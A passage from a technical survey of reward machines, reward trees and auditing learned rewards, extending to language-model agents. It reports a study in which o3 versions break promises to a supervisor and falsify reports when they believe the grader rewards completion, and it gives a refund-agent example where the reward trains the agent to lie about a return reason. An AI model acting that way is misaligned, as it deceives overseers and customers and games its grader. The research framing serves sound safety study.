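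This changes the person's task from judging every possible behaviour to judging one. People need no knowledge of automata to answer a question such as "The agent delivers the coffee, leaves, and comes back with nothing. Should it be paid again?" Hurley and colleagues recommend showing edge cases automatically, and Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a single one is. Work on trained agents gives this approach some support. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people judged whether an update had improved or harmed an agent. Demonstrations chosen to highlight informative differences made them significantly better at this and reduced their bias towards assuming that the update had helped. Nobody seems to have tried such demonstrations with reward machines.

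### What these checks miss

Each check covers only the property someone chooses to test. For example, a designer could check whether the agent can ever earn a reward without visiting the coffee machine. The program would delete the coffee edge, find no path from u0 to a reward, and correctly report that the agent can't. The faulty reward machine still passes this test. Equivalence checks likewise miss mistakes that both versions share, because the two versions give identical rewards.

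Other faults lie outside the machine. If the coffee is for one particular person but "office" is true in every office, the proposition is wrong, but the diagram looks the same. If the detector fires whenever the agent passes the office's glass door, the machine will reward the agent for walking down the corridor. Someone has to test the detector on real observations to find that fault. No search can find a goal that nobody wrote down, such as keeping the coffee in the cup, because the sequences it examines contain only the chosen propositions.

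### Reward trees and their cost in performance

The reward trees of Bewley and colleagues are also learned from comparisons. They sort each step by questions such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a fixed reward.

The algorithm uses the comparisons to score each whole trajectory. It then sets each leaf's reward to the average of these scores, weighted by the fraction of its time each trajectory spends in that leaf. It adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and afterwards removes questions that contribute little.

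The researchers measured how much this readability reduces the agents' performance. They trained agents on rewards from trees and from neural networks, using 1,000 simulated comparisons per run and ten runs per task. The table shows the median loss relative to an agent with the true reward, where 100% means the agent did no better than a random one. A negative loss means the learned reward worked better than the true one.

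| Aircraft task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase an aircraft that turns at random | −3% | 4% |
| Land on a runway | 1% | 5% |

The trees did worse on all three tasks, but only slightly on two of them. Both kinds of model could handle error rates of up to about 20% in the comparisons without a significant drop in performance, far more than REMAP could handle.

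A tree also lets an auditor trace a reward back to the answers that produced it. In one tree for the chase task, a leaf gave a very low reward for flying below the altitude limit. Bewley and colleagues found 49 comparisons between a trajectory that had visited this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf instead, and all 49 favoured the latter. They also found faults in the tree. The true reward favoured a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the tree made no distinctions below 43.3. Another leaf gave a high reward based on a single step in one trajectory.

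However, Bewley and colleagues inspected the tree themselves and had the true reward to compare it with. An auditor who has only people's answers would find it harder to know that 20 was the right distance. The study does not test whether anyone else could find these faults, which is the same gap that Siu and colleagues found in the temporal-logic papers.

### Auditing a neural reward model

Poor results with formulas don't show that people would do better with a neural network, since neither capture-the-flag experiment included one. But there are methods for auditing neural rewards, and a fair comparison has to include them.

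In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards using saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. They found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, which could make a reward fail when those features change. However, the saliency methods often highlighted changes in the reward that did not matter.

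Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, addressed part of this problem by simplifying the reward before plotting it. Two rewards can be equivalent even if they look very different. For example, potential-based shaping changes the reward for each step but not the best policy. Their method searches for a simpler equivalent reward, which was often much easier to understand.

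These studies are too old to show how well people could audit the neural reward models of 2025 and 2026. Auditors can still test such a model without looking inside it, for example with Muslimani and colleagues' measure of agreement with an expert, which needs only the reward's scores. They could also extract an automaton from the network, as Weiss and colleagues did, and run the searches described above on it, although the automaton may not match the network on every input.

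Testing from the outside depends on which trajectories the auditor tries. If a fault affects one trajectory in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, which the auditor then has to recognise. But training pushes an agent towards whatever earns the most reward, so the agent may find a fault that is far too rare to appear in the sample. An auditor can also train agents against the reward and watch what they do, but even if none of them exploits a fault, another agent still might.

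The graph search gives a definite answer for the reward machine itself, but if the event detector is a neural network, it needs the same kind of sampling as a neural reward model. Sampling the detector may be easier, since "is the agent in the office?" usually has a clearer answer than "how good was this behaviour?" To measure how much a reward machine helps auditors, researchers could plant the same fault, such as the repeated reward for coffee, in a reward machine and in a neural reward model. They could then assign a group of auditors to each, give both groups equal time and the best tools for their model, and count how many in each group find the fault.

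## Finite-state rewards for language-model agents

Most of the tasks so far took place in grids or on simulated robots, where someone had to build a detector for every event. A language-model agent works mainly with text, reading requests, writing messages and calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or make a payment. The software around it records every call and its result, so a few lines of code can check whether a payment went through. For events like this, the detector errors that Prob-IRM has to handle are rare. But much of what makes an agent good at its job, such as tact, is not recorded as an event.

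### How these agents earn rewards

The simplest reward is an execution check, in which a program inspects the result. In the tool-use environment of *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the agent earns 1.0 if its calls include a reference sequence and leave the underlying program in the expected state. This needs no judge, but each task needs a reference solution, and an agent that reaches the expected state without making the reference sequence of calls earns nothing.

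Where no such check exists, a model does the scoring. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, distinguish scalar reward models, which are language models with an added layer that outputs a single number, from language-model judges, which write out their reasoning and then pick the better answer. Judges also measure success, as in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), where GPT-4o reads the full record of tool calls and results and decides whether the agent solved the task.

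A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train language models to imitate students in a physics game and a pharmacy simulation. In one setup, a judge answers a fixed checklist of yes-or-no questions about each attempt and justifies each answer in a sentence. It also receives a table of statistics so it doesn't have to count actions. A program then accepts or rejects the attempt, allowing a few failed questions in each category.

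According to *ResT* (2025), the most common approach is to give a single reward after all the tool calls. Such a reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Toolathlon, one of the benchmarks in *Choosing Before Acting*, takes about 13.5 tool calls per task. If one wrong call ruins a task, an agent that gets each call right 90% of the time completes about 24% of tasks of this length, but only 0.5% of tasks with 50 calls. Many training methods score each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task. If the agent made eight attempts at a 50-call task, all eight would fail 96% of the time, and it would learn nothing from them.

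Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find this problem throughout *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. Researchers have responded by adding signals for individual steps, for example with process reward models, which score each step as well as or instead of the result. Chen, Wang and Qu also warn that training and evaluation may rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A reward machine used for both would carry this risk, because a step missing from the machine would go unnoticed in both.

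### Judging long trajectories

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge whole trajectories in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. They built 1,171 pairs of trajectories, each pair showing two attempts at the same task with the same tools. The tasks involve planning, recovering from tool errors, refusing unsafe requests, and noticing when no available tool helps. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models, and the rest contain planted errors. A panel of language models decided which attempt in each pair was better. Two people also compared 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86).

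The best of 21 evaluators picked the better attempt 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Evaluators with similar averages had very different strengths:

| Evaluator | Average | Hard planning over several user turns | Refusing unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (judge) | 69.1% | 47.5% | 78.4% |
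| GPT-5 (judge) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |

The hard planning category has only 73 pairs, so the two lowest scores in that column are not clearly different from guessing.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. Judges that read both attempts together dropped the most. However, very few pairs are this long. The average trajectory has between 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, depending on the category, and the longest has just under 30,000, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if it contains both attempts. Counting turns of the conversation gives a different picture:

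| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, the judges were more accurate on the longest conversations than on the shortest, while the scalar models' accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy does drop on very long trajectories, but not steadily, and which kind of evaluator loses more depends on how one measures length. GPT-5 and the other judges tested are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

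A finite-state machine could prevent some of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe. Judges often rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged, or for calling tools that the task did not need. They also tended to overlook safety violations at the end of long conversations with many helpful turns. A program can detect a repeated call in the log, and a rule against a forbidden call applies equally after two turns or 60. But judges also favoured agents that carried out the original plan after the user had changed the request. A machine could correct this only if its event detector recognised the change, which requires understanding the user's message.

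Judges that make mistakes can still be useful. On a separate benchmark for tool calls, Wang and colleagues had evaluators choose the best of four attempts. Random choice scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, and a perfect choice would have scored 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

Judges also do better when they can look things up. Hu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, one written with a reference document and the other without. GPT-4o identified the better answer 54% of the time on its own and 63% with external tools. A much smaller model that they trained to use tools reached 91%, though on the same kind of pairs it was trained on. A tool log could give similar help to a judge of agent trajectories, though these results are for written answers.

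A score for a whole attempt can also hide faults in single actions. Radmehr and colleagues tested one reward that compared summary statistics of each simulated student with those of real students. When they used it to train a model that chose one action at a time, a third of the resulting trajectories contained mechanical repetition, which the reward could not detect.

### Agents that learn what the grader wants

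Even if a reward is accurate throughout training, the agent may have learned to satisfy its grader (the program or model that scores its work) rather than to do what its developers want. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

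Two copies of a model train on thousands of synthetic documents, with a different set for each copy. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. Both copies then take the same test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then faces a coding task that tempts it to break the promise. If the two copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the grader's wishes or the leadership's.

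The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training:

| Version | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose over the training run, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. Models that other researchers had trained to exploit their rewards were more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original models. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The o3 results come from unfinished versions with artificially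 implanted beliefs, so they do not show how often released models behave this way.

A reward machine is also a grader, and exact rules do not prevent this problem. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would earn the reward, but it may not if that belief changes. However, a reward machine that reads tool logs can keep running after training and block a forbidden call before it takes effect, so the rule holds whatever the agent has learned.

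### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent should verify the customer's identity, look up whether the order qualifies, issue the refund and send a confirmation, in that order. Each step is a tool call, so a program can read the events exactly from the log. A reward machine for the task could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
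|---|---|---|---|
| u0: nothing checked | identity tool returns "verified" | u1 | 1 |
| u1: identity verified | policy tool returns "eligible" | u2 | 1 |
| u2: refund allowed | refund issued | u3 | 1 |
| u3: refund issued | confirmation sent | uA (done) | 1 |
| u0, u1 or u3 | refund issued | uR (failed) | −5 |

All other events leave the state unchanged and give no reward. The last row covers refunds issued before the checks are complete and second refunds for the same order. The machine handles only orders that qualify, and a complete version would need another branch for refusals.

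The log can't show whether the agent was courteous or used sound judgement when the customer's story was unclear, so a neural model scores these qualities. When the agent completes stage i, the model reads the messages from that stage and gives them a score q_i between 0 and 1. The agent then earns

reward for stage i = 1 + 0.5 × q_i

A forbidden refund still subtracts 5 from the agent's reward and ends the episode. Before a forbidden refund, the agent can complete at most three stages and earn 4.5, so without discounting, courtesy can't offset the penalty. The agent also can't earn more by prolonging the conversation, because it can complete each stage only once. RLAF trains a neural reward to reproduce an automaton's rankings, whereas here the rules stay outside the network, where a person can read and change them.

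Here are three conversations with invented quality scores, the same in every stage:

| Trajectory | Machine alone | Neural model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct order, courteous | 4 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| B: correct order, but curt, and ignores a question about when the money will arrive | 4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| C: courteous, but issues the refund before looking up the policy | −4 | 0.9 | −3.55 |

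Neither component alone ranks B correctly. The machine scores B as high as A, although A gives better service, and the neural model scores B below C, although C issued a refund without checking that the order qualified. The combined reward correctly ranks A first, B second and C third. An execution check on the final state might not separate them, since C's order may turn out to qualify. A neural model that also read the tool log might detect the early refund, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes miss it.

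Dividing the conversation into stages also shortens the neural model's input. If a 40,000-token conversation is divided into four equal stages, each has 10,000 tokens. But a model given only the last stage can't detect whether the agent has broken a promise it made in the first. A summary of the earlier stages would help, but it could leave out the promise.

Some exploits get past both components. Suppose the policy tool requires a reason for the return. The customer has changed their mind, which does not qualify for a refund, but the agent enters "arrived damaged". The tool returns "eligible", and the agent issues the refund and politely confirms it. Every event occurs in the right order, the customer is delighted, and the agent earns about 5.8. An agent that enters the true reason gets no further than u1 and earns about 1.5, so this reward trains the agent to lie.

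If the refusal branch gave as much reward as a refund, most of the incentive would disappear, though some would remain if the neural model gave higher scores to conversations with happy customers. Searching the machine for faults would not reveal the exploit, because the machine does what its designer intended. A common rule against fabrication might not catch it either. The planning rubric of Wang and colleagues penalises an agent for attributing facts to a tool that the tool did not return, but here the tool did return "eligible". A judge could compare the reason in the call with the customer's own words, if someone thought to ask for that. The machine could then use the judge's answer as a new proposition, but the detector for that proposition would be a neural model rather than an exact check.

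### Milestone rewards in current training

Several recent methods reward intermediate steps without a full reward machine. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) trains models to use tools on images. The model can earn up to 1/N for each of the N required tools, plus a bonus for matching the required sequence exactly. Under such a reward, an agent that issued a refund first and verified the customer's identity afterwards might lose only the bonus.

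BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), uses an event detector with a single proposition, a function Φ(s, a, s′) that returns 1 if a step completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Φ detects events such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detects moves to a page closer to the right product. BEACON divides each trajectory at these milestones and assigns credit both within the segments and across the whole trajectory. Φ depends only on the current step, so it can't check the order of the milestones unless the environment state records what came before.

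*MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from the agent's own attempts. It treats patterns that recur in successful attempts as candidate milestones and patterns that recur in failures as traps. Rewarding the candidates directly could give credit to the wrong steps, so the method weights them by reliability. Prob-IRM has a related difficulty, because one cannot tell from success alone which common steps were necessary.

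*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues for milestone feedback because web agents often get stuck in unproductive loops or fail to identify the next step. *ResT* breaks multi-turn tool use into single steps, each with its own reward signal. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed GPT-4o by 1.5% on basic multi-turn tasks, although the method also reweights individual tokens during training.

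None of the structures whose source is clear came from human comparisons. BEACON reads its milestones from the environment, *MileGPO* infers them from final rewards, and the image-tool reward starts from a list of required tools. Yang and colleagues, who used a model checker to fine-tune Llama 2, supplied the traffic rules themselves. It may be sensible to do without comparisons for the refund agent's structure too, since the shop has probably already written down the order of the steps. Comparisons would be more useful for training the model that scores courtesy and judgement.

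Rewarding the stages does not ensure that the agent keeps track of them. Allchin also ran a preliminary version of the hidden-automaton test on a language model. Before training, the model tracked part of the hidden state over short sequences. After 300 rounds of reinforcement learning with PPO on each of three random seeds, its reward had not improved, and the probe recovered the state about as well as before. The length over which the model had to count mattered more than the number of states or the model's size. A designer could avoid the problem by writing the current machine state into the agent's prompt, much as ARM-FM gives its agents an instruction for each stage.

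### Subtasks in any order

Unlike the refund task, many tasks have no fixed order. If an agent has to collect ten documents for an insurance claim in any order, a plain reward machine needs 2^10 = 1,024 states, as with ten checkpoints, and there are 10! (about 3.6 million) possible orders. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) propose three extensions in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*.

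A numeric reward machine adds a counter for the remaining subtasks, so one state can stand for "documents still missing". This makes the machine short and easy to read. But an agent can't learn from it directly, because the state is the same whether one document is missing or ten. A program has to expand it into the full machine first, so the counter saves the designer time without reducing what the agent has to learn. The counter can only go down, and the agent may complete at most one of the counted subtasks per step.

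In an agenda reward machine, each state has a label that lists the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the number of transitions from the start. A program merges states with identical labels, which removes duplicates that arise when completing subtasks in different orders leads to the same situation. The number of possible lists of remaining subtasks still doubles with each additional subtask.

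A coupled reward machine splits each of these states into one for every remaining subtask, and the agent occupies all of them at once. The agent learns one policy per subtask, so ten documents need ten policies. It also keeps a table that estimates how many steps remain from each coupled state, and uses these estimates to choose the next subtask. For ten documents, the table has 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 entries, which is more than the number of states in the plain machine, but each entry is a single number. The quickest way to finish one subtask can leave the agent badly placed for the next, so the reward for a subtask also depends on the length of the whole episode. Without this adjustment, agents settled on worse solutions.

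Levina and colleagues tested the coupled version in gridworlds, in WaterWorld and on a simulated running robot. In a 10×10 grid where the agent delivered boxes one at a time, plain reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes, while the coupled method found an optimal policy for eight. It was also the only method that taught the robot to visit four positions in any order. With three positions, it learned more slowly at first than methods that replay experience from every machine state.

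Coupled machines are harder to audit because a reader can no longer follow a single state through a trajectory. The user also has to write the machine and specify which subtasks are interchangeable. REMAP cannot use this information, so it would have to find all 1,024 states by asking questions before anyone could simplify the result.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. The machine can put symbols on top of the stack and later remove them in reverse order. It could, for example, check that an agent closes any number of nested permissions in the reverse of the order it opened them. A plain reward machine can do this only up to a fixed depth. A stack does not solve the problem of unordered subtasks, since the machine can read only the top symbol.

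The stack also makes the machine harder to check and learn. A reader has to keep track of the stack's contents as well as the machine state. Because the stack can grow without limit, a program can no longer compare two machines by trying every pair of states. L* and REMAP, which build finite machines, would need changes before they could learn a machine with a stack.

The 1,024 states are manageable for a language-model agent. A program can track ten documents with ten yes-or-no variables, and the same language model can act in every state without a separate policy for each. A person can read the ten variables as a checklist, which is much easier than reading the state diagram. The number of states becomes a problem again if the machine has to be learned from comparisons, because even a one-sentence rule would then take thousands of comparisons to learn.
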